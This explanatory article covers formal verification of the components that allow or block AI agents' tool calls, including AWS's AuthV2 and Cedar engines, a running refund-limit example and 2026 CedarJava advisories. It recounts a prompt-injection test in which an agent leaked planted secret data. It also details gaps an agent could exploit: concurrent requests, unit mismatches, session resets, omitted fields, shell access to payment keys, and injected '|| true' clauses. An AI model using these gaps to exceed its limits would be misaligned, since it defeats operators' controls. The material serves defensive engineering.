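# Formal Verification of the Software That Enforces Limits on AI Agents' Actions

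## What an enforcement component does and what a proof about it says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise written statement of what it must do. For decades, mostly people who build operating-system kernels, compilers and aircraft control software used it. More recently, some researchers and companies have applied it to the software that stands between an AI agent and the things the agent can affect. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as sending an email, running a command or paying out money. The enforcement component is the part of that software that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect, and the policy is the set of written rules it applies.

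A developer could instead put the rules in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They asked an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to summarise and email a document containing planted instructions to send top-secret material to an outside address. An agent whose prompt forbade leaking such data leaked it in all five trials. With a check outside the model, the agent leaked nothing. We can't infer much from five trials on a small, old model about how often today's models would follow such instructions, but the case for an outside check doesn't depend much on that rate, because a program that compares a number with a limit returns the same answer however persuasive the document is.

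Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds. The shop's rule is that no single refund may exceed $100 and the agent's refunds may not exceed $500 in total.

### From the model's text to the payment

To run a function, a language model includes a request in an agreed format in the text it produces. A parser turns the request into a tool call, a structured message with the function's name and arguments. A typical call, in a test script from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, names a function for processing refunds and supplies an order number, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product". A check on that call can use its structure alone, without interpreting the model's reasoning.

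An enforcement component suspends the call before the surrounding software runs the function. In FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, the component finds the message that led to the call and waits until its event log has caught up with that message. It then collects facts about the action and its arguments, the requester's identity (from validated credentials), and what happened earlier in the run. It sends these facts to the policy engine, which evaluates the request against the policy and returns allow or deny. In FORGE, a denial overrides a permission, and a default applies if the rules yield neither. An allowed call proceeds to the real tool, while a blocked call returns an explanation to the agent, which may try something else.

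AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial version of the same arrangement. A policy engine checks requests at a gateway, a server that carries the agent's tool traffic, so the check runs outside the agent's code. Developers can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization policies, and the engine denies any request that no rule permits.

### The reference monitor

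The underlying idea goes back to 1972, when the US Air Force commissioned a panel to work out how people with different security clearances could share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer. The panel was worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program he liked. An agent that has read planted instructions is in much the same position, since it is inside the system, holds valid credentials and may attempt anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), which presents a monitor for agents' shell commands, adopts Anderson's framework by name.

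His central concept is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson laid three requirements on any mechanism that implements it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs. No action reaches its target without passing the check, a condition that later writers call complete mediation.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

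The panel applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely.

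The third requirement is the one that leads to proof. Before anyone certified a system, Anderson wanted a proof that the model of the system is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. Most of the difficulty in verifying enforcement components for agents is in demonstrating that correspondence.

### The refund check as a function

Let *s* be the total refunded so far and *a* the amount of the new request, both in dollars. The check and its effect on the running total are:

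```
check(s, a) = allow    if 0 < a ≤ 100 and s + a ≤ 500
              deny     otherwise

next(s, a)  = s + a    if check(s, a) = allow
              s        otherwise
```

The claim that matters to the shop is that executed refunds total at most $500 after any finite sequence of requests, whatever their order or size, if the total starts at 0.

The proof is by induction on the number of requests. Before any request the total is 0, which is at most 500. Suppose the total after *k* requests is *s*, where *s* ≤ 500, and request *k* + 1 arrives for amount *a*. If the check denies it, the total is still *s*. If the check allows it, the new total is *s* + *a*, which is at most 500 because the check allows only requests that keep the total within that limit. Either way the total after *k* + 1 requests is at most 500, so the claim holds for sequences of every length.

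The proof does not depend on where the requests came from, so it holds even if the model is confused, hostile or far cleverer than the person who wrote the check. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) achieve this by representing the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the right type. They then prove the property for every value it could return.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and writing one is harder than it looks. The proof above does not depend on the condition 0 < *a*. Without that condition, a request for minus $100 passes the check and lowers the counter. If the payment service ignores negative refunds, no money comes back, and the agent can pay out an extra $100. The theorem remains true of *s* because the counter still never exceeds 500, but *s* no longer measures what the shop has paid.

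### Testing, proof and refinement

A tester would run the check on some sequences and look for a total above $500. With amounts in whole cents up to $100 there are 10,000 possible refunds, so there are 10^40 sequences of ten, and any test suite touches a vanishing share of them. Anderson made the same complaint about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems in his day. A team that gets in has found a flaw. A team that fails has shown nothing, and the security of the system is simply unknown. (None of the known teams had failed.)

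Tests have the large advantage of running the real program, with its real database and compiler, whereas the induction above was about a few lines of mathematics. A proof on paper is enough for a function this small, but real policy engines are much longer, so researchers use software to check their proofs. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks every step. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks code against its written specification using an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exist. These tools make errors in a proof much less likely, but they don't establish that the mathematics in the proof matches the program that actually runs.

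Refinement is the usual way to connect a simple specification to a detailed program. Suppose the shop's real program keeps no counter and instead stores each refund, in cents, as a row in a database. A database matches a counter value *s* if its rows add up to 100 × *s*, so an empty database matches *s* = 0. The proof must then show that if a database matches *s* and the program takes a step, the specification permits a step from *s* to a value that matches the new database. By the same induction as before, every run of the program then has a matching run of the specification, so the rows can never add up to more than 50,000 cents. Moon and Varshney's definition follows this pattern and also requires the safety property to carry over from each abstract step to the matching concrete step.

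Every chain of refinements ends somewhere, and the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but have no proof of their own make up the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on these parts, not that they deserve trust. Sistla and colleagues list theirs: the operating-system kernel, the layer that traces system calls, the driver for the temporary filesystem, the network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. Most of this software is much larger than the verified policy engine.

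### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose the agent has refunded $450 and two requests for $50 arrive at once. The first check reads 450 and passes, because 450 + 50 ≤ 500. Before the program adds the first refund to the counter, the second check also reads 450 and passes. Both refunds go out, and the total is $550. The induction contains no error, but it assumes that the program finishes each request before starting the next, which this program does not do. The overshoot can also be much larger than one refund. Ten simultaneous requests for $100, made when the counter is at $400, would bring the total to $1,400.

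The standard fix is to make the check and the charge one indivisible step, so that no second request can read the counter in between. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents something close to what the shop needs. Its enforcement core, written and verified in Lean, limits how often a task may use each permission, though it counts uses rather than dollars. It charges the quota before the tool runs, and the charge stands if the tool fails, so the count may overstate what happened but shouldn't understate it. However, the proofs cover only calls that run one at a time. This restriction matters because agentic systems are often concurrent and, as Palumbo and colleagues note, their events need not have any single meaningful order.

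Nothing in the theorem ties the number 50 to fifty dollars, so a mismatch in units is another gap. If the shop wrote its limits in dollars and the tool calls carry cents, a $50 refund arrives as 5,000 and the check blocks it, which someone will soon notice. The opposite mismatch is worse because it lets oversized refunds through. If the limits are 10,000 and 50,000 cents and amounts arrive in dollars, a request for 9,000 passes as if it were $90 and the shop pays out $9,000. Five such requests fit under the cap. The tool's declaration may not specify the unit. In the example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a money-transfer tool takes an amount declared only as an integer.

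Other software also has to supply the running total. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that standard Cedar rules consider only the current request. For rules about history, AWS uses Dogwood, a language built on Cedar. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Dogwood turns a condition about past events into an extra field of the request, and the interpreter fills in that field from the event history before Cedar makes its decision. Cedar can therefore apply its rules correctly to a wrong total. In AWS's service, the history covers a single session and the caller supplies the session's ID, so a $500 cap built this way applies to each session separately. AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, and that such a limit is therefore not a security control against a determined caller.

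Suppose the agent also has a tool for issuing store vouchers, and a $200 voucher costs the shop about as much as a $200 refund. If voucher calls go straight to the voucher service, the check never runs. If they pass through the check but the rule adds up only refunds, the check correctly applies the rule and allows them. The shop loses the same amount in both cases, but the first is a failure of mediation and the second is a mistake in the rule, and different people would have to fix them.

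Mediation is hard to establish when the agent has general tools, because a gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. An agent that can run shell commands and can find the payment provider's key in a configuration file may be able to issue refunds without the refund tool. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at the layer where software dispatches tool calls cover only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor sits lower, at the host machine's input and output. Moon and Varshney concede that if a framework offers the agent a generic shell, the guarantee is only as strong as the controls on that shell.

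Then there is the checker that denies everything. Replace the check with a function that always returns deny: the total stays at 0, the theorem holds, and the shop has bought a useless agent. A specification needs a second half, here that the check must allow any request with 0 < *a* ≤ 100 and *s* + *a* ≤ 500. This can happen by accident. One of AWS's sample rules forbids a transfer if another transfer completed within the last minute. AWS points out that if the author makes the rule match requests instead of completed transfers, it matches the very request under decision, and no transfer ever goes through. "No two transfers within a minute" would be perfectly true of that system. (Language models that write specifications are prone to a related fault, producing statements that hold because they demand nothing.)

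Most real policies fall somewhere between useful and useless, and making an agent safer can make it much less useful. Palumbo and colleagues tested a FORGE policy on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in an agent's working material. Adding the policy cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Shivakumar and colleagues treat safety and usefulness as separate properties, and their offline analysis searches for useful completions of a task as well as forbidden ones.

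A rule can also fail to match what its author meant, and no proof about the engine could reveal the mismatch. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds must be "limited to $500 or less". The rule printed beneath it tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. This error does little harm, but an engine that applies the rule correctly will reproduce it every time. The shop's own words "in total" would cause more trouble, because AWS's rules about history need a time window of at most 24 hours. The nearest available rule caps refunds at $500 per session within a day, and somebody has to notice that this is a different rule. Checks on tool calls alone also cannot enforce some things the shop might want, such as refunds only for customers who are telling the truth.

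Finally, the enforcement system has to be running. AWS lets an operator put a temporal policy in a mode that only logs what it would have decided. This is sensible for a trial, but every refund goes unchecked until someone switches the policy to enforcement. The system also depends on the operating system and the hardware, which Moon and Varshney place outside their theorem. Anderson likewise assumed that the hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults.

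### The six conditions

Sorting these failures by what went wrong gives six things that must all hold before anyone can say that a deployed system obeys its policy:

1. The rule says what was meant. (The printed rule refuses $500; the cap leaves out vouchers.)
2. The policy engine decides as the rule says, which includes allowing what the rule allows.
3. The running program behaves like the artefact that was proved. (The proof took requests one at a time.)
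4. The facts the checker reads are true. (Cents arrive as dollars; a new session hides the old total.)
5. Every action passes through the check.
6. The hardware, operating system and configuration leave the check intact.

These conditions can overlap. The two simultaneous refunds break the third condition because the program interleaves requests, while the proof covers a system that does not. They could also count under the fourth, since the second check read a stale fact. Either classification is fine as long as somebody deals with the problem.

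Others have drawn up shorter lists. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always run is the fifth condition, his requirement that nobody can tamper with it falls mostly under the sixth, and keeping the mechanism small makes the second and third achievable. He explicitly left out the identification of users, which is a fact the checker reads. Moon and Varshney name three sources of failure in a deployed system: a refinement proof that fails, an effect that bypasses the modelled interface, and a policy that does not match the intent. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on complete mediation and on faithful observation, meaning that the facts given to the policy correctly describe what happened. They leave the correctness of the policy to whoever writes it.

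A proof typically addresses the second condition, and with refinement it may also cover much of the third. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent (the union bound). Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions has a 0.5% chance of failing over a year. The total risk is then at most 6 × 0.5% = 3%. If a proof about the engine reduces the second condition's chance of failing to 0.01%, the bound falls to 5 × 0.5% + 0.01% = 2.51%.

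These numbers are invented, and others would make the proof look more valuable. If the engine had a 5% chance of failing before verification and the other conditions stayed at 0.5%, the same proof would have cut the bound from 7.5% to 2.51%. The value of verifying an engine therefore depends heavily on how likely it was to fail compared with the other conditions. The calculation also treats failures as accidents, which understates the risk when an attacker, or an agent determined to get a refund through, keeps trying until it finds whichever condition doesn't hold.

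## Two verified authorization engines: Amazon's cloud access checker and Cedar

Amazon has applied formal verification to two production authorization engines, which decide what users and programs may do. The proofs are connected to the running code in different ways, and this affects which bugs can reach production. For the engine that guards Amazon's cloud, a team proved a new implementation correct and translated it into Java. For Cedar, the rule language that AgentCore uses, a team proved theorems about a small formal model and then tested separately written Rust code against it.

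*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, calls the cloud engine AuthV2 and its predecessor AuthV1, both pseudonyms. More than 200 Amazon services together call the engine over a billion times a second. Each call supplies the customer's policies and a request that specifies who wants to do what to which resource and includes some extra data. The engine returns an explicit deny if any rule forbids the request, an allow if some rule permits it and none forbids it, and an implicit deny if no rule applies.

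AuthV1 had been in use for about ten years. The team already had tests, several rounds of code review and outside penetration testers, but found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change wouldn't break something for a customer. Proving AuthV1 correct was impractical because the Java verifiers of the time handled its exceptions and mutable data poorly. The team therefore spent four years building a replacement in Dafny. Customers relied on AuthV1's existing behaviour, so the replacement had to reproduce it, but the public documentation described that behaviour only semiformally.

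### Recovering the specification

In the first phase, the team used AuthV1's code and documentation to write a specification of what it did. The specification was simple, precise enough for proofs, and executable, so that they could run it beside AuthV1 and compare the answers. Dafny couldn't yet produce Java in early 2020, so they began with a temporary version of about 1,100 lines in Scala, which works with Java.

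Pattern matching shows what such a specification looks like. A policy might let a user called eve read files named `photo-*.jpg`, where `*` stands for any run of characters and `?` for any single character. With Dafny's syntax removed, and with *c* and *d* standing for single characters, the specification of matching is:

```
match("", "")          = true
match("", d + t)       = false
match("*" + p, "")     = match(p, "")
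match("*" + p, d + t)  = match(p, d + t) or match("*" + p, t)
match(c + p, "")       = false                               if c is not "*"
match(c + p, d + t)    = (c = d or c = "?") and match(p, t)  if c is not "*"
```

In the fourth line, the star either ends or matches one more character. A reader can check these lines against the documentation in a few minutes. They are unsuitable for production because trying both options at every step can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the strings.

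To compare the specification with AuthV1, the team generated random policies and requests and looked for cases where the two programs gave different answers. Purely random inputs are nearly useless for this because a random request almost never matches a random rule, so both programs deny it at once and most of the code never runs. The team instead wrote generators by hand to produce requests that were likely to match. After about three person-months, the tests exercised 83% of the instructions and 72% of the branches and had exposed 13 differences, all of which the team corrected.

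The team also proved 52 lemmas about the specification. One shows that a matching deny rule produces an explicit deny regardless of the other rules. Another shows that two stars in a row match the same strings as one. The lemmas check the specification against what people expect of the engine, while the tests check it against AuthV1's behavior. Any AuthV1 bug that nobody noticed and no lemma covers is presumably in AuthV2 too.

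### Proving the implementation and translating it

In the second phase, the team wrote an efficient implementation with essentially one method for every function in the specification. Dafny checks a proof that each method returns the same value as its function on all inputs. The efficient pattern matcher steps through the pattern and the text with two counters, and its running time grows with the square of the length. It takes 220 lines, of which 111 only help the prover and are removed by the compiler. The whole engine has 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof.

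Maintaining the proofs also took a lot of work. Dafny's SMT solver searches for much of each proof automatically, and an unrelated change to the code or the tools can cause a previously successful search to fail. Most changes broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team eventually cut the number of fragile proof obligations from 41 to 4, mostly by hiding definitions from the solver and revealing them only where a proof needed them. As a result, the string-processing module grew from 800 lines, 300 of them proof, to 1,200 lines, 1,100 of them proof. Teams that plan to verify an enforcement component that changes every week should allow time for this work.

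The implementation relies on Java's own lists and strings, which the team did not verify but described in 1,557 lines of axioms, statements that Dafny accepts without proof. One axiom is that appending list *x* to another list yields the old contents followed by the contents of *x*. This axiom is hardly controversial, but every theorem about the engine depends on all the axioms being true. If an axiom defined a string's length as its number of characters, most emoji would have length one in the proof but length two in the running program, because Java counts 16-bit units. Dafny could then accept a loop that reads the wrong positions in real strings. Two contradictory axioms would be worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction and Dafny would accept a proof of anything.

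In the third phase, the team translated the Dafny code into Java. Dafny's standard compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read, so they wrote their own compiler for DafnyLite, a restricted part of the language. It translates the source almost line by line into 3,303 lines of Java that look handwritten. Engineers who had operated AuthV1 could then review the new code without learning Dafny, which Chakarov and colleagues consider crucial to the decision to launch.

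Nobody has proved that the DafnyLite compiler preserves a program's meaning, although CompCert's developers proved this for their C compiler. A bug in DafnyLite could therefore produce Java that violates a theorem about the Dafny source. Besides the human review, the team ran a tool over the Java to rule out null-pointer errors, unintended side effects and two other kinds of mistake. The team also generated random programs, compiled them with both DafnyLite and the standard compilers, and compared the results. These comparisons exposed multiple bugs in DafnyLite, which the team fixed.

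### A thousand trillion comparisons

Shadow testing means running a new system beside the old one on live traffic, with only the old system's answers taking effect, and recording every difference. The team did this throughout 2023, starting with 0.1% of requests and gradually increasing to all of them. The team went through eight iterations of AuthV2 and found seven mismatches, each caused by an inaccurate or incomplete specification.

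One mismatch arose because the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to simplify the proofs, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through a global cloud anyway. AuthV1 kept them, so the two engines sometimes disagreed in production. For example, if a rule allows access until 0.5 seconds past noon and a request arrives 0.7 seconds past noon, AuthV1 refuses the request. The verified engine, without milliseconds, treats both times as exactly noon and allows it. Other mismatches involved corner cases of wildcard matching and the representation of Unicode text. The Dafny proofs were valid, but they showed that the implementation matched the specification, and more proofs of that kind would not have revealed the missing milliseconds.

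The eighth iteration agreed with AuthV1 on 10^15 requests, which is about 11.6 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. If two engines disagree on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), which drops below 5% once *np* exceeds 3. So 10^15 requests without a disagreement rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* above 3 × 10^−15. At a billion requests a second, a *p* at that limit would still produce one disagreement about every four days. The evidence is also weaker than the formula suggests, because live requests are far from independent. Many are near-copies of one another, and few are likely to resemble what a careful attacker would send.

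The proof covers every possible request, including those nobody has sent yet, but it shows only that the engine meets its specification. Shadow runs on the requests customers sent check the specification, the axioms and the compiler together, but don't cover other inputs. I don't think either method alone would have been enough for an engine this widely used.

The team launched AuthV2 in early 2024 and kept AuthV1 running as the shadow for another month. They found no differences between the two and switched AuthV1 off. AuthV2 is also about three times as fast, partly because the proofs let the team rewrite slow code and prove that the new version met the same specification. No optimisation caused a mismatch.

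### Cedar's model and its seven theorems

Cedar had no predecessor to match, so its designers could define correct behavior themselves. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how they wrote that definition as a formal model in Lean and wrote the production engine separately in Rust.

A Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid` and names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource. It may add conditions, which can read attributes of the principal or the resource. Conditions can also read a record called `context` that holds data about the request, such as the time or the arguments of a tool call. The authorizer allows the request if at least one permit rule is satisfied and no forbid rule is, and otherwise denies it.

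The Lean model covers the evaluator, which works out whether each rule is satisfied, the authorizer, which combines the results, and the validator, which looks for mistakes in rules before anyone uses them. The model has 1,673 lines, about a tenth of the 15,693 lines of production Rust, and 5,714 lines of proof go with it. The team proved seven properties:

- **Forbid trumps permit:** if any forbid rule is satisfied, the decision is deny.
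- **Default deny:** if no permit rule is satisfied, the decision is deny.
- **Explicit allow:** if the decision is allow, some permit rule was satisfied.
- **Order independence:** reordering or duplicating the rules does not change the decision.
- **Sound slicing:** evaluating only the rules that the engine selects as relevant gives the same decision as evaluating them all.
- **Validation soundness:** a rule that the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as reading a field that doesn't exist.
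- **Termination:** every Cedar function finishes.

Default deny and explicit allow are logically equivalent, so there are six distinct properties. An authorizer that denied every request would satisfy all the properties about decisions. The model, which the team treats as the specification, rules out such an authorizer because it returns allow under the stated conditions. A Rust engine that denied too much would fail the comparison with the model without contradicting the theorems about decisions.

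### A forbid rule that Cedar ignores

Suppose the shop from the previous section writes its single-refund limit in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 };
```

Suppose also that the refund tool refunds the whole order if the amount is missing. The agent requests a refund on a $750 order and leaves the amount out. The permit rule has no further conditions, so it is satisfied. The forbid rule produces an error because the request has no `context.amount` field. Cedar ignores rules that produce errors, according to its documentation. That leaves one satisfied permit rule and no satisfied forbid rule, so Cedar allows the request and the shop pays out $750.

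"Forbid trumps permit" sounds as if it has just failed, but the theorem is about forbid rules that evaluate to true:

```
if   some forbid rule f in the policy set has evaluate(f, request) = true
then decision = deny
```

AWS also states the theorem for a forbid rule that the request satisfies. In the refund case, the rule evaluates to an error, so the request doesn't satisfy it. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this case. A shop owner who has heard only the slogan would probably expect more protection than the theorem provides.

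Ignoring a broken permit rule makes the system stricter, while ignoring a broken forbid rule makes it looser. Cedar could instead deny whenever any rule produces an error, but then one badly written rule could block legitimate requests. An application can adopt the stricter behaviour itself, because the engine returns a list of the rules that produced errors along with its decision, and the application can refuse to proceed if that list isn't empty (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

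The intended remedy is to validate the rules against a schema, which declares the types of users and resources, the actions, and the data that comes with each action. The shop's schema can require every refund request to carry an integer amount. The validator then accepts the forbid rule above and would reject one that misspelt `amount`. But AWS's *Verification Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) states that the soundness theorem holds only if the schema is consistent with the entities and the request. A refund request without an amount breaks the schema, so the theorem does not cover it and the forbid rule still produces an error. The shop therefore has to validate each request as well as the rules, and reject any request that doesn't conform.

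The schema could instead declare the amount optional. The validator would then reject the forbid rule, because it reads an optional field without first checking that the field is there. A hurried author might repair it like this:

```
when { context has amount && context.amount > 100 }
```

The validator accepts the repair, no error occurs, and the $750 still goes out, because the condition is now simply false when the amount is missing. A version that works forbids the refund unless the amount is present and small enough:

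```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has amount && context.amount <= 100 };
```

The author could also put the limit in the permit rule. Then, if the amount is missing, that rule is not satisfied, and the default deny applies unless another rule permits the refund.

Even when the rules and requests are valid, the theorem excludes only type errors. A sum too large for Cedar's 64-bit integers still produces an error, which can make Cedar ignore a forbid rule that adds two amounts.

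### Testing Rust against Lean

Disselkoen and colleagues used differential testing, giving the Lean model and the production engine the same rules, data and requests and looking for different answers. They had also considered two ways of getting a proof about the running code. They rejected compiling the Lean model to C and deploying that because few developers know Lean, the generated C is hard to debug, and a bug in Lean's compiler could have introduced memory errors. They rejected verifying the Rust directly because the available tools couldn't handle enough of the language.

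The tests run daily for six hours on each target and generate millions of inputs for most of them. As with AuthV2, much of the skill is in generating inputs that test something meaningful. One generator creates a schema, then data that fits it, then rules and requests that use the data. Even so, 35.5% of its conditions were just "true" or "false", which test almost nothing. The team added another generator that reduced the share to 9.7%.

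The team found 4 bugs while attempting the proofs, all in the validator, and 21 more through random testing. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports 25 bugs from testing, a count from when the model was still written in Dafny. One of the 4 bugs could make the validator run forever. The team found it while trying to prove that a recursive function terminates, which Lean requires before accepting the function. Random testing missed this bug because inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

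Only 10 of the 21 bugs were found by comparing the Rust engine with the Lean model. The other 11 came from testing properties of the Rust code alone, such as whether printing a rule as text and parsing it again gives back the same rule. In one of the ten, the two versions measured the length of a string differently, and the team dropped that feature from the language. In another, the Rust engine accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and the model didn't. In a third, the model wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an address. A test aimed at combining several permit and forbid rules found no bugs, so the bugs were in the handling of values and text rather than in the logic that makes a forbid rule override a permit rule.

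The parser, written in 4,114 lines of Rust, turns the text of a rule into the structure the engine evaluates. It has no Lean model because the team had no library support for writing one and wasn't sure what it could prove about it. The theorems therefore don't cover parsing, and if the parser misreads a rule, the engine can correctly apply the misread version. Printing rules and parsing the output again exposed six bugs, including incorrect handling of patterns with wildcards. But this test starts from well-formed rules, so it can't show how the parser handles malformed text. The team later found one parser bug that caused a crash and another that let malformed rules through.

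Disselkoen and colleagues list those two among nine bugs that their testing missed. The most worrying is an incorrect implementation of `in`, the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group. The bug was in the Rust evaluator, a component with a complete Lean model, but the random generators never produced an input that triggered it. A proof that the Rust code matched the model, like the one for AuthV2's Dafny code, would have had to cover that input.

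Cedar has also changed since then. According to AWS, changes between Cedar 2 and Cedar 4 include different behaviour for `isInRange`, a function that tests whether an internet address lies in a given range. Whoever maintains the proofs has to account for such changes, as do people whose rules use the function.

### Security advisories from 2026

Five flaws made public in 2026 were in software around the Rust engine or in a different implementation of the language. OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes one in a package that connects Cedar to Express, a framework for web applications. Suppose only administrators may list all users at `/users`, while anyone who has logged in may view a single user at `/users/{id}`. An attacker could request `/users/?x=1`. The package included the part after the question mark when matching the address, so it treated `?x=1` as a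 user's ID and checked with Cedar whether the attacker could view a single user. Cedar correctly allowed that, but Express ignores the part after the question mark when it chooses which code to run, so it returned the full list. The same can happen with an agent if the checker and the tool interpret a call differently.

CedarJava, which lets Java programs use the Rust engine, had three flaws that became public in July 2026. One of them involves the key `__entity`, which the text format for requests reserves for references to users, groups and resources. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) explains that CedarJava did not stop ordinary data from using this key. If an application copied keys from a source such as request headers, an attacker could make the engine treat plain data as an entity reference, which matters if a rule reads that data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50975 · Maven · Com.Cedarpolicy:Cedar-Java*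 (2026) recommends a workaround that also protects the refund rule, which is to validate requests against a schema. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) lists no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

Another CedarJava flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), affects applications that build rule text from user input. CedarJava didn't escape special characters, so an attacker could add `|| true` to a permit rule to make it unconditional, or `&& false` to a forbid rule to stop it from ever applying. Cedar's documentation warns against building rules from strings and recommends templates instead.

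The last of the three was a reversed test in the function that compares identifiers, which made an identifier count as different from itself and equal to a missing value. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-57856 · Unknown · Cedar-Java* (2026), the error doesn't affect Cedar's decisions, which the Rust engine computes, but it may affect applications that do their own identifier comparisons.

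The security company Aikido (2026) reported that cedar-go, a separate implementation of Cedar in Go, applied time-zone offsets backwards. It converted noon in a time zone two hours ahead of universal time to 14:00 universal time instead of 10:00, so a permission due to expire at that moment would have lasted four hours too long. The tests of the Rust engine do not cover cedar-go.

Cedar's differential tests could hardly have caught the flaws in the Express package and CedarJava. The tests pass correctly formed requests and rules to the engine, but the flaws are in other software, mostly the code that prepares requests and rules for the engine.

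### The conditions that each proof covers

Both projects address the second condition, that the engine's decisions follow the rule. AuthV2's proof covers both allowing and denying requests, because it shows that the implementation returns the same answer as the specification on every input. Cedar's theorems establish properties of its formal model's decisions, and the model's definition specifies when it must allow a request.

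The two engines differ most on the third condition, that the running program behaves like the artefact that was proved. AuthV2's proof covers the Dafny source of the production code, but the compiler, the library axioms and the Java runtime still rely on trust and testing. Cedar has no proof about its Rust code, so only testing connects the model to the program. Chakarov and colleagues claim higher assurance for AuthV2 on this point. The faulty `in` operator supports their claim, and at least three of them also worked on Cedar, so it does not come from a rival team.

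Neither proof establishes the first condition, that the rule expresses what its author meant, although Cedar's validator catches misspelt fields and some rules that can never apply. Cedar's soundness theorem assumes only a weak form of the fourth condition, that the facts are true. It assumes that the request conforms to the schema, and a request that gives the amount as 50 when the refund is $5,000 still conforms. The fifth and sixth conditions lie outside both proofs. According to Cedar's documentation, the application is responsible for establishing who the user is and keeping attackers from changing the rules and data. The application also has to call the engine before it acts.

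## Proofs about the rules themselves: Greenlight, OpenShell and CEL

One version of the shop's refund rule allowed a $750 payout because the request had no amount in it. Cedar applied that rule correctly, so no proof about Cedar's engine could have exposed the mistake. A policy analyser can expose it by turning the rule into a formula and searching for a request that the rule allows but the shop would want to refuse. Google, NVIDIA and AWS have each released such a tool, either for rules that govern AI agents or for rules that AI agents write.

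### Searching for a forbidden request

The faulty rule forbade a refund if the request had an amount and the amount was over $100. A second rule permitted every other refund. Let *p* be true if the request includes an amount, and let *a* be that amount in dollars. The policy and the shop's requirement become:

```
allowed     =  not (p and a > 100)
acceptable  =  p and 0 < a and a ≤ 100

query       =  allowed and not acceptable
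```

A request satisfies the query if the policy allows it and the shop's requirement rules it out. An SMT solver searches for such a request by splitting the formula into cases and eliminating whole ranges of values at once. Cedar's 64-bit integers allow 1.8 × 10^19 amounts, too many to try one by one. Here the case where *p* is false is enough to find a match, because the policy allows a request without an amount and the requirement doesn't. The solver can therefore return the request that cost the shop $750.

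The corrected rule allows a refund only if the amount is present and at most $100, so `allowed` becomes *p* and *a* ≤ 100. A missing amount no longer satisfies the query, but *a* = −100 does, the negative refund that could have let the agent pay out an extra $100. Adding *a* > 0 to the rule makes `allowed` and `acceptable` the same formula, so the solver reports that the query is unsatisfiable.

An unsatisfiable query is a proof about every request the formula can describe, but it doesn't cover anything the formula leaves out, such as whether the tool counts in dollars or cents. A counterexample is easier to interpret because it is a specific request, which an engineer can test on the real engine. If the solver times out or returns "unknown", the policy's author has learned nothing about the policy, and a deployment script that counts a timeout as a pass will eventually approve a bad rule.

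The author can also swap the two halves of the query and search for requests that are acceptable but not allowed. This catches a policy that denies every request, which would pass the original query.

### Google's port rule and NVIDIA's built-in checks

The Common Expression Language (CEL) is a language for writing short conditions. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, can use it in rules about what may run. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verifier for CEL built on the Z3 solver. Google worries that AI agents now draft and rewrite policies, and may fit a policy to the existing tests while getting everything else wrong.

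One of its examples is a condition on network ports, where `||` means "or":

```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

The verifier's validity check determines whether a condition is true for all inputs by looking for an input that makes it false. Here, any port above 80 and at most 1024 makes the condition false, and the verifier returned 81.

Whether port 81 reveals a bug depends on what the rule's author intended. Google describes an engineer who assumed that every request would use either a low port or a high one, and for that engineer the counterexample does reveal a bug. If the author meant to block the ports in between, the rule works, and "is this always true?" was the wrong check to run. Google also describes the low range as "under 80", but the rule accepts port 80 as well. The verifier can't detect this mismatch because the English description isn't part of the formula.

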